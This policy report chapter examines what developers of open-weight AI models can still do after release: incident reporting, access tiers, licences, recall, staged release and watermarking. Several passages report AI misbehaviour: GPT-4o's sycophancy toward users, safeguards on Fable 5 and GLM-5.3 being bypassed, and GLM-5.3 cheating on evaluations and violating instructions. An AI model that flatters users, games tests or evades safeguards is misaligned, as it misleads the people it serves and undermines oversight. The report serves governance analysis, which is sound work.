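A developer that publishes its weights can fully keep a promise to report incidents it learns about. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. A company usually has to send it within a set period after the incident. Information sharing, by contrast, is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments.

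Suppose a hospital discovers that an attacker used a modified open-weight model to break into its network, and sends the developer a copy. The developer can check whether the model is derived from its own, test which safeguards are missing, inform the authorities, warn other companies and correct its published risk assessment. It can't tell how many other people have the same model or whether the attacker has used it elsewhere, although a company that hosts a model could probably answer both questions about its own service. Stopping further attacks would be much harder for the developer than investigating and reporting this one.

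If a company has to report only what it happens to learn, it can avoid reporting anything by not looking. CAISI's workshop participants already saw too few incentives to report incidents. A better promise would add a limited duty to look where an open releaser can see. The company could commit to reading and answering outside reports, scanning the main repositories for derivatives at regular intervals, and retesting its own copy when someone publishes a new attack. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly does this. According to Tse and colleagues, it requires providers of open models that pose systemic risks to track serious incidents as well as report them.

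Governments should also be careful when interpreting an absence of reports. If a host with good logs reports no serious incidents in a year, that is some evidence that few occurred on its service. The same report from a developer that has published its weights is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on where the developer looked for incidents.

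## Limits on who may use a model and for what

A host that finds misuse in its logs can slow or close the account, because the customer needs the host's servers for every further reply. The host can also decide beforehand which customers get which abilities. This helps with requests that are dangerous from most people but part of the job for a few.

Suppose a security company wants code that exploits a weakness in a client's web server, so that it can test the client's defences. A criminal might ask for the same code in the same words, and a filter that reads only the request can't tell the two apart. The host can look at the customer as well:

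1. The company applies for wider access, proves its identity and explains its plans. Banks call this kind of check "know your customer".
2. If the host approves, it relaxes its filter on hacking for that account alone. Other customers still get refusals.
3. The host limits how many requests the account can send, and keeps a record of them.
4. If someone uses the account for anything else, the host closes it. Because it knows who the customer was, it can turn them away if they apply again.

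A host can treat a vaccine laboratory's questions about viruses in the same way. Toh and Jain want to extend the idea to all AI systems, with three tiers of access. Anyone could use weak models made for teaching, even anonymously. Users of stronger models would have to register, pass identity checks and accept usage terms that get stricter as the models improve. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, whose weights nobody would publish. Regulators, not developers, would run the tiers.

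### Framework clauses that need a gatekeeper

The joint pledges hardly mention limits on who may use a model and for what, but some safety frameworks, including Meta's, list them as safeguards. The framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab published in July 2026 isn't specific to open-weight models. For models in its middle risk zone, it relies on identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy the model.

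Tse and colleagues, who adapted that framework for open weights, point out that all three measures require the developer to control the interface between users and the model. A company that promises to reserve a model's hacking or biology skills for vetted users can't keep that promise if it publishes the weights. It can give those users early access, but their access stops being exclusive once the weights are public.

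### Licences and use policies

An open releaser's main substitute is a licence, which gives people permission to use, copy and modify the model, sometimes on conditions. The share of models with a licence that sets conditions on use grew from almost nothing in mid-2022 to over 20% within 18 months, according to research cited in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025).

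Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) is one of the stricter licences. By its own terms, it binds anyone who clicks "I Accept" or who uses or distributes any part of the model. It incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans crimes such as terrorism and fraud but also many activities that can be legal, including military uses and operating critical infrastructure. Users may not remove safety measures either, so training away Llama 4's refusals breaks the licence. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement.

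A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which programmers have used for ordinary software for two decades, sets few conditions and doesn't restrict what a model is used for. The Japanese project LLM-jp chose Apache 2.0 for its latest models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues that people who intend to misuse a model may ignore restrictions, while honest users have to work out whether their plans are allowed, which may put them off useful research. LLM-jp still thinks that users have ethical responsibilities, but it keeps these out of the licence.

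OpenAI also released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, but describes the permission as subject to a separate usage policy. In the policy's two sentences, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, and users agree to obey the law. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that a government can run gpt-oss on isolated, classified computers with no usage policy to negotiate. The same government would need Meta's permission to use Llama 4 for military work.

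The terms for Inkling, the Thinking Machines model, are less clear. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the licence as Apache 2.0, but a post in a Hugging Face discussion, *Apache-2.0 license clarification*, claims that a long acceptable use policy also applies to the weights, not just to the API. Nvidia (2026), which offers the model through its own service, lists such a policy among its references. An independent mirror of *Inkling* offers the model under Apache 2.0 and adds no restrictions on use. The mirror's operator can't cancel any conditions Thinking Machines has set, but people who download the model there may never see them.

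| Model | Licence | Conditions on use |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | A long list of banned uses, which is part of the licence |
| LLM-jp-4 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, plus a two-sentence policy | Obey the law |
| Inkling | Apache 2.0, plus a longer policy | Unclear whether the policy binds people who download the weights |

A developer may not be able to combine Apache 2.0 with a use policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for limits on use, because the licence grants broad, unconditional rights and lists every condition for passing the work on. If this is right, OpenAI loses little, since its users have to obey the law anyway, but a developer that bans many uses could lose all of those bans. The paper also finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models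 have permissive licences. Alibaba's Qwen models make up 19.2% of the total, and their model cards don't refer to the company's usage policy.

### What it takes to enforce a licence

To enforce the Llama 4 licence, Meta would first have to learn that someone had broken it. Meta provides an email address for reporting violations, but *New Tools are Needed* argues that developers still lack good ways of tracking whether users comply. Meta would then have to identify the user, which is easy if the user is a company with a product on sale but may be impossible without the platform's help if it is an anonymous account that has uploaded a derivative model.

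Once Meta identifies a user who has broken the licence, it can terminate the licence, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Meta cannot check that they have done so. If they refuse, Meta has to sue in California, because the licence gives that state's courts exclusive jurisdiction. A Californian judgment is useful against a company with offices or customers in the United States, but much less useful against someone in a country whose courts won't enforce it.

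The licence's legal basis could also fail. Open-source licences are essentially copyright licences, and it is still uncertain whether copyright protects a model's weights. Meta could argue instead that the user broke a contract. That argument is strong against somebody who clicked "I Accept", but weaker against somebody who got the file from a friend and never saw the terms.

A developer can also enforce its terms privately, by sending a warning or ending a licence. Public lawsuits would therefore be an incomplete record of how often developers enforce their terms.

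### Asking for names before a download

Some developers try to find out who their users are by gating the download, so people must apply or accept terms before they can get the file. On its *Request Access to Llama Models* page, Meta tells applicants to give their legal name, date of birth and full organisation name. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a Swiss model released under Apache 2.0 with a gated download that records each person's agreement to a use policy. Such a record would help in court because it shows that the user knew about the rules.

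A form is a weak identity check unless someone compares the answers with documents. Even a thorough check covers only the first person to receive the file. Meta's licence lets approved users give Llama 4 to others, who must receive a copy of the agreement but don't have to fill in the form. A developer could ban sharing, but a single user who ignored the ban could supply everyone else.

Tse and colleagues expect identity checks to move to the platforms that distribute models and the companies that run them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests developers might in future give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. That could work for a small group with strong reasons to protect the file. But the model wouldn't be open-weight in the usual sense, because the public couldn't download it.

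### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

A licence's restrictions on use help only if people who later use the model, or models built from it, know about them. A fine-tuned model keeps the original's abilities, but the licence stays with it only if the person who fine-tuned it copies the licence onto the new model's page.

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected data on 2,142,823 public Hugging Face models in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between models and the models they were made from. They used software to search licence texts for restrictions such as bans on surveillance or malware. On 200 texts that a person also checked, 96% of those the software flagged contained restrictions, and it flagged 91% of all the texts that had them. The researchers found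 1,916 original models with restrictions and 133,812 descendants of those models within ten steps.

Visible restrictions faded quickly. Xu and colleagues fitted a curve with a half-life of 1.31 steps. On that curve, about 59% of descendants still show a restriction after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

They also found that the public record was good enough to tell whether any restrictions applied to a model in 38% of cases one step from the original, but in only 9% at seven steps. This test is strict, because a derivative with no licence information fails it even if its page links to a Llama original whose terms are easy to look up. A patient investigator could probably settle a larger share of cases, but an ordinary user is less likely to follow the chain back.

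Merging models causes some further loss of licence restrictions. When people combined restricted models with unrestricted ones, 6.6% of the results had a permissive licence, against 4.5% when all the parents with usable licence information were restricted. Both rates are low, and differences in the models' ages may explain part of the gap. Missing licence information is a much bigger problem than relicensing under permissive terms. In a separate analysis, *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found that half of the models made directly from Google's Gemma family had lost their licence information.

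A software repository can preserve licence terms better than Hugging Face does now. Xu and colleagues compared Hugging Face with PyPI, the main repository for Python software, where packages list the other packages they depend on in a form that computers can read. They scored licences from 0 (permissive) to 1 (strict) and followed packages that depend on strictly licensed ones. The average score fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. These licences mostly govern how people share code, not what they use it for, so the comparison doesn't show whether limits on use would last as well.

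Hugging Face could help by requiring every model to declare a licence, with a restrictive one as the default when nothing is known. In a simulation, applying this rule to three-quarters of the unlabelled models delayed the point at which at least 80% of descendants fail the test from seven steps to about twenty on average. Requiring models to inherit their parents' terms had little effect until enforcement was nearly complete, because many unlabelled models have no labelled ancestor.

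All of these results concern what people can see, so they don't show whether a restriction is legally binding. A restriction may still bind someone after its label is gone, and may be unenforceable even when clearly labelled. Labels also don't stop people who have read the terms and ignore them.

### Filter models for people who want them

Some developers publish filter models with their weights, and companies can use these to limit what their own customers do. OpenAI, for example, offers gpt-oss-safeguard-120b as a separate download. A company building a homework helper on an open-weight model could use a filter to check each question before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the pupil. The company then has a host's power to block content on its own service, without building the filter from scratch. The UK AI Security Institute lists this among the benefits of releasing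 filters with open-weight systems.

The filter restricts only the customers of companies that choose to use it. A developer could make using the filter a condition of the licence, but would then face all the problems of enforcing a licence.

### Firms with a reputation to lose

Most companies may follow a licence without being sued, because they have lawyers who read it and customers who would object if they broke it. Some evidence supports this. Databricks, which sells access to many companies' models, lists the licence and use policy for each and makes its customers responsible for following them. Meta answers developers' questions about what its terms allow, which a company planning to break them would have little reason to ask. One question concerns staff who live in the European Union but work for a company based elsewhere, because Meta doesn't license the Llama 4 models that handle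 images to people and companies based in the EU.

Restrictions probably prevent some everyday harm. Llama 4's policy bans fake reviews, unlicensed medical practice and discrimination in hiring, and a business tempted to do one of these might drop the idea after its lawyers read the policy. But careful companies will also drop some harmless projects when they aren't sure of the rules, which is the problem LLM-jp describes.

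Safety frameworks, however, are mostly about catastrophic attacks, and the prospect of breaching a contract won't deter someone who plans to release a pathogen. A developer can reasonably expect its licence to influence businesses, but shouldn't count it as a safeguard when estimating whether a model's residual risk is below the threshold.

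## Recalling, correcting or halting a released model

A developer that has relied too heavily on its safeguards may want to take back a model people are already using. A promise to "recall" a model can mean three things. Withdrawing the model means ending everyone's access to it. Correcting it means giving every user a repaired version, an earlier version or a new safeguard. Halting means stopping the current deployment, or the next one, when a danger appears. A developer that hosts its model can keep all three promises, sometimes within a day, but one that has published the weights can keep only part of each.

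### Switching off a hosted model

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models three days after their release. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce.

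The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic complied but objected that such a narrow finding didn't justify "recalling a commercial model". In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

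On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Anthropic could obey so quickly because the models ran only on its own servers and those of its cloud partners. If it had published the weights on 9 June, anyone who downloaded them in the first three days could have kept using them, whatever the government ordered. A host can also reverse a withdrawal, as Anthropic did, so it can act on weak evidence even at the risk of a false alarm.

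The power to withdraw a model can hurt customers, though. Hosts also retire old models routinely. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how this affected public code on GitHub that depended on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and estimated that 82% of the switches to another model came after the shutdown date. In a sample that two people checked by hand, 40% of these late switches were repairs to software in use. Someone who has downloaded a model never faces this deadline, and a hospital that runs one on its own machines can't lose it overnight because of an order to the developer. This is a reason for many users to choose open weights, but it also means the developer can't promise to withdraw the model.

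### Deleting a model that people have downloaded

A developer that has released a model's weights can delete its own download page, shut down any service it runs, and ask repositories and hosting companies to remove their copies. Microsoft has tried this more than once.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The hosting company OctoAI, which had put the model into service just before Microsoft withdrew it, ran its own toxicity test and continued to offer it.

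In August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns text into long audio conversations in several voices. On 5 September, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". A copy of its documentation, *VibeVoice-TTS*, marks the larger of two versions as disabled but still links to the smaller one. However, *vibevoice-models*, a collection on Hugging Face, includes a copy of the larger version that someone uploaded on 4 September.

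Microsoft would struggle to have such copies removed, because it released VibeVoice under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the model. The person behind another copy, *VibeVoice 7B*, relies on that licence and invites any rights holder who disagrees to file a copyright complaint with Hugging Face. To demand takedowns, a developer would need a licence it can terminate, such as Meta's for Llama 4, and would still have to find each copy.

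Platforms also decide what to remove by their own rules. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the platform had deleted models that imitated the Chinese president's singing voice but kept similar ones of President Biden. And a developer can choose a channel that no platform controls. Mistral released its first model as a torrent, which people download in pieces from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* reported that this model would readily explain how to kill one's wife.

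Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that reproduce the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models, and users organised an archiving effort on Discord. 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. We can't tell from that figure what share of the banned models survived, but it is evidence that volunteers will save thousands of models if they have some warning.

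### Does a takedown still reduce access?

One reply is that a takedown can be useful without destroying every copy, because many people look for a model only on the large platforms and give up if they don't find it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues accept that a model can become much less accessible when companies stop serving it, although existing copies remain.

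Deleting a released model's page can disrupt its use, and the copies that survive aren't necessarily popular. When the start-up Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, programs that looked up the old address stopped working unless their users had saved the files. Nair posted instructions for pointing the software to another copy. One copy on Hugging Face, *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, includes a file identical to Runway's original, but its page recorded only three downloads in a month. People may well have used other copies, so this figure doesn't measure total use.

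However, Runway's deletion mostly inconvenienced ordinary users, and someone who wants to misuse the model can follow the same instructions. A takedown is therefore most useful against casual misuse, such as a teenager making fake nude images of a classmate. A small obstacle may be enough to stop that kind of misuse, although the Civitai archive makes the obstacle smaller.

Another reply, from Tse and colleagues, is that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. If hosting companies also agreed to stop offering such a model, most people would lose access to it in practice.

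This is probably right for the first weeks after a release, but the barrier tends to fall as people compress the model. A year after Microsoft withdrew the larger VibeVoice, someone was offering a compressed version, *VibeVoice 7B GGUF for audio.cpp*, that needs about 13.3 gigabytes of memory on a single consumer graphics card and produces speech several times faster than real time. VibeVoice is small, with about 7 billion weights, so it doesn't show whether the same will happen with the largest models. But Muse Spark Open is over a hundred times larger, and Meta says it needs only two desktop computers. Hardware also improves after a release, which makes the same file easier to run. A developer could reasonably treat cost as a delay that gives defenders time to prepare, but not as a form of recall.

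### Correcting a model for every user

OpenAI corrected a hosted model for all its users in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence of events:

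- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began sending out the update, and finished the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching how people used the model, the company concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host adds to every conversation, which removed much of the problem.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

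OpenAI's tests had not predicted any of this. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to deploy measured sycophancy.

Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which they describe as irreversible. The model was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found the same fault in gpt-oss, it could have changed only the copies on its own servers and the file on its download page. It couldn't have changed anyone else's system prompt, and there was no earlier version of gpt-oss to go back to.

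The comparison is fair about the developer's powers, but it leaves out an advantage of downloaded models. OpenAI's control of ChatGPT let it fix the faulty update, but also let it deliver that update to users within two days without announcing it in advance. People running a downloaded model choose whether to install an update, so a bad one would spread more slowly, and cautious users could wait. That choice doesn't help when the fault is in the first version, as any fault in gpt-oss would have been.

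Before it brought Fable 5 back, Anthropic also made a correction by training a new classifier and applying it to every customer at once. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which customers had to accept. People who download a model can leave out such a classifier, either to use the blocked technique or to avoid having harmless requests blocked.

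### Who would install a correction

The effect of publishing a corrected version of an open-weight model depends on whom the fault harms. A clinic whose model gives wrong drug doses or flatters people in distress will want the correction and only needs to hear about it. But people using a model to build malware will want to keep the version that helps them. A promise to correct faults can therefore do a good deal to prevent accidents, but very little to prevent misuse.

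Even users who are willing to switch models do so slowly. Kim found that the median switch away from a retired hosted model came 39 days after the shutdown date, although requests to the old model were supposed to fail from that day. Longer notice seemed to help. Only 13% of switches away from OpenAI's Assistants API were late after a year's notice, compared with 89% of switches away from Anthropic's models after 60 to 114 days' notice. Leaving the Assistants API required rewriting code, not just changing a model's name, which may also have encouraged people to plan ahead. A developer that publishes weights can give as much notice as it likes, but the old model never stops working, so users have less reason to hurry.

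Derivatives make correction even slower. A company that has fine-tuned the faulty version has to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected one and test the result. In Kim's data, applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of 6 added lines of code to switch models, while those with a fine-tuned model needed 693. These were hosted models, and adapting to a lightly corrected version of the same open-weight model should take less work than moving to a different one. But a fault in a popular base model can remain in thousands of derivatives, and many of their makers have moved on to other projects.

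A developer that has published a model's weights can improve its chances of recalling or correcting the model by starting with the companies that host it. Each platform that offers Muse Spark Open, for example, could replace the model for all its customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Meta can't force the platforms to do this, but there are few enough that it could contact each one.

Everyone else is harder to warn. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), a study of software built on ready-made models, suggests that repositories publish information about each model, including any retirement date, in machine-readable form. A company's software could then alert its programmers that a model they use has a known fault. Publishing a warning this way would take the developer little effort and would reach users who never revisit the download page, but not those who run the model offline or have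 renamed their copy.

### Halting a deployment

Most of the safety frameworks that METR studied name conditions for halting a deployment. A developer that hosts its model can pause a rollout while only a small share of customers has the new model, or suspend a service already in full use. A developer that has published the weights can stop offering the model, but it can't stop people who already have copies from using them to cause harm.

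In the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues write that if a developer discovers only after release that its model belongs in the red zone, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". They thereby concede that the developer has nothing left to halt, but they don't specify who has to respond or how quickly.

Meta's framework no longer requires staff to stop developing a model that poses a critical risk. Stopping development is one of the few emergency measures that work equally well for open and hosted models, because nobody outside the company has the model yet. A developer that publishes its weights has fewer other measures to use in an emergency, so it gives up more by dropping this one than a host does.

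A developer that discovers a danger in published weights can still decline to publish a successor. Existing copies stay in circulation, but the developer avoids making the problem worse by releasing a model that would probably be more capable. However, users who depend on the old model miss the improvements and safety repairs that a successor would have brought, and a competitor may publish a similar model within months.

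The developer may do more good by warning the people at risk than by warning the people who have the model. If it learns that its model can exploit a type of weakness in web browsers, it can privately give browser makers examples and time to fix the weaknesses before it announces the problem. If the danger is biological, it can alert companies that make DNA to order so they can check certain requests more carefully. The developer can give these warnings without controlling anyone's copy of the model. They work best when it has made contacts and a plan before release, and much less well against dangers that have no quick fix.

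A developer that publishes a model's weights could promise that, if the model proves dangerous, it will stop offering it within a set number of hours, ask named platforms and hosts to do the same, publish a correction if one would help, and warn likely targets of misuse. These promises would be more useful than an unqualified promise to halt deployment, because outsiders could check whether the developer had kept each one. To keep a complete halt possible for longer, the developer has to delay the upload and let a limited group use the model first.

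## Releasing in stages before publishing the weights

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and publishes the weights last, if at all. Until then the developer hosts the model, so it can monitor users, correct the model and withdraw it. This lets it perform its post-release duties for a limited time, and what it learns can help it decide whether to publish the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend staged release for models in their yellow zone.

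OpenAI set the precedent in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. It first published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the others over the next nine months, ending with the full model in November, and reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### What a developer can do at each step

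The stages of GPT-2's release differed in model size. In its July 2026 proposal, Thinking Machines instead varies who may use a model and how.

Vetted testers get access first, through the developer's servers. They use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before anyone else can use it. Thinking Machines compares this to responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and leaves time for a fix. The developer knows every user at this stage, so it can even keep a promise to reserve dangerous abilities for approved people.

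The next stage is monitored general access. Anyone can sign up, so the developer can no longer vet each user, but it still has all the usual powers of a host.

Hosted fine-tuning goes a step further by letting customers retrain a model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Customers of Thinking Machines' Tinker service, for example, can use their own data and training methods. This provides much of what people want from open weights. The winning team in an AI security contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Fine-tuning also allows more serious misuse than prompting alone, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which even harmless training data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. The host therefore has to screen the data and test the retrained models. It can do both, whereas an Anthropic employee considered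 these checks infeasible in 2023 for a model with widely available weights.

| Step | What the developer can do | What it gives up at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Approve each user and use; monitor, correct and withdraw the model | Knowing and approving every user |
| Monitored general access | Log, filter, ban, correct and withdraw | Knowing that everyone uses a version it has tested |
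| Hosted fine-tuning | All of that, plus screening training data and testing the results | Control over copies that other people run |
| Publication of the weights | Retest its own copy, act on reports, and control its own service | – |

The order of the stages can vary. Thinking Machines would give vetted defenders fine-tuning access before the public gets any access. It would also let vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals. The researchers should do this on the developer's machines so that no copy of the model gets out.

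A developer can also return to an earlier stage at any point until it publishes the weights. For example, if hosted fine-tuning causes problems, the developer can switch it off and keep the rest of the service running.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, briefly staged the release of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at hacking. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected" as it extended the last phase of training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser engine into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from 24.4% for its predecessor. Z.AI intended some improvement, since it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good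 at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters, quote a researcher at Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese developer had publicly delayed weights for safety reasons before.

Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then Z.AI opened wider access and the API, and finally it released the weights. But the first two steps overlapped. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model on the day of the announcement, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions from $18 a month.

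Z.AI planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Z.AI acknowledged in August that it could not control how people used or modified the model after publication.

Z.AI has published little of what it learned during the two weeks. The model card contains the hacking scores from the August announcement but no results from the safety evaluation, and it mentions no changes the company made in response to its partners' findings.

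More results appeared after the weights were published, including a CAISI assessment on 17 September. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and so has an interest in the comparison. A month later, Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, described tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model completed multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

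Outsiders could probably have run many of these tests on the hosted model in August, as the British and American institutes had done with Kimi K3 in July. Z.AI could still have acted on a bad result then.

### What a short stage can miss

Common faults soon become obvious on a busy service. For example, OpenAI took about two days to notice that GPT-4o had become sycophantic. Attempts at serious misuse are rarer, so a short release stage can easily end before the first one occurs.

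Suppose somebody tries to use a service for a major attack once every 60 days on average, at random times, and the host detects every attempt. The chance of seeing at least one attempt in a stage of t days is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is about 21% for two weeks and 95% for six months. With these invented numbers, the host would see no attempts in about four out of five two-week stages, even though the danger was real.

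Real attackers can also wait for the weights. If a developer announces that it will publish them in two weeks, a criminal has little reason to risk detection on a monitored service in the meantime. Thinking Machines hopes that monitored public access will reveal patterns of misuse that could appear once the controls are gone. It will probably reveal careless and casual misuse. To learn what a patient attacker could do, the developer has to ask testers to act as one, turn off the filters for them, and let them retrain the model.

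### Time for defenders

Even if a developer learns nothing about misuse during a stage, defenders gain time to repair their software. Anthropic relied on this argument when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

However, fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of 629 that had been patched, or about 12%. The true figure may be higher, since Anthropic may not hear of every fix. Part of the delay comes from human work, such as checking what AI agents find. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes an earlier search for new flaws in which AI agents produced 759 crashes, from which people checking by hand confirmed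 only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Two weeks is very short by comparison. When GLM-5.3 came out, Z.AI opened a public register of flaws found by several organisations in its disclosure programme. On 18 August, about ten days before the weights were due, noze counted 2,436 entries, and the details of 2,383 were still secret under embargo. Some of those flaws may already have had fixes, but maintainers probably could not deal with most of the rest in ten days.

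Defenders had more time than this suggests, because closed models had given them a head start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview more than four months before Z.AI published its weights, which fits the lag AISI had estimated in July. Z.AI's own delay mattered most to defenders to whom Anthropic hadn't given access. Z.AI argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

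Vetting also holds back defenders who aren't on the list. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which it could already download, to investigate a break-in after guardrails had stopped American models from helping. A long hosted stage would make unvetted defenders wait for the developer's approval.

The case for staging also depends on the danger. Software companies can use a few months to release fixes, but that may not be enough time to develop and distribute a vaccine.

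### Pressure to publish sooner

Competition limits how long a developer will wait to publish its weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 ties with Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model, on a general index of abilities. If people can already download a similar model, a developer that holds back its weights risks losing users, and the delay gives less protection. It may then shorten its stages, and its competitors have the same reason to shorten theirs. Thinking Machines also sees a reason for speed in how quickly models improve, since what defenders learn from one can soon be out of date.

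However, developers also have some financial incentive to delay publishing the weights. While the weights are private, no other company can host the model, so the developer collects all the revenue from it. Z.AI sold subscriptions to GLM-5.3 throughout the delay. A developer that earns money this way can afford a longer stage than one that gives its models away.

Releasing one model in stages doesn't necessarily delay related models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash while those of the main model were still to come. The smaller model may not have needed the same caution, but a company could publish most of a dangerous ability early this way.

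### What a pledge would have to specify

Thinking Machines says the main questions its proposal leaves open are what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes in a model's abilities or accessibility should pause the process, and how to measure whether society is ready. The company plans to publish access criteria and stop conditions later. Until it does, almost any sequence of steps would be consistent with the proposal, including one in which it never publishes the weights.

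The same gap affects GLM-5.3. Z.AI said it would complete its security assessments before publishing the weights, but it announced the two-week schedule at the start. Completing an assessment doesn't mean passing it, and Tse and colleagues, who include Z.AI staff, don't mention any result that would have stopped the release. If no result could have stopped it, the two weeks only delayed the release, even if that helped defenders.

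For outsiders to judge whether a developer has kept a promise to stage its releases, the pledge would have to specify:

- who gets access at each step, and whether testers can remove the safeguards and retrain the model, as downloaders will be able to;
- how long each step lasts at least, with no publication date until the evidence is in;
- which results allow the next step, which ones stop it, and who outside the product team decides;
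- when the developer will publish those results, which should be before the weights;
- which smaller or related models the same rules cover.

A developer that met these conditions could fairly claim to have monitored and corrected its model during the hosted period. It would also have better evidence for the judgement about residual risk that paragraph IV of the Seoul text requires. But once it publishes the weights, it can no longer meet the wider reading of paragraph V. A pledge that relies on staging should therefore state that the developer's duties to monitor, restrict and correct other people's copies end at publication.

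## Watermarks in open image and audio generators

A developer might still be able to fulfil a duty to watermark generated media after publishing a model's weights, because it can try to build the watermark into the weights. Every downloaded copy would then mark its own output without the developer having to control anyone's computer. How well this works depends on whether the watermark survives the changes people make to the model.

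Under commitment 5 of the White House text, companies can mark audio and images with provenance data (a record of where a file came from), a watermark (a signal hidden in the image or sound itself), or both. The mark must identify the service or model that made the content, but it doesn't have to identify the user. The commitment also requires a tool for checking content.

The promise covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its marking system, and sets no deadline for developing it. It also excludes content that people can easily tell from reality, and content designed to be recognisable as the company's AI, such as an assistant's default voice.

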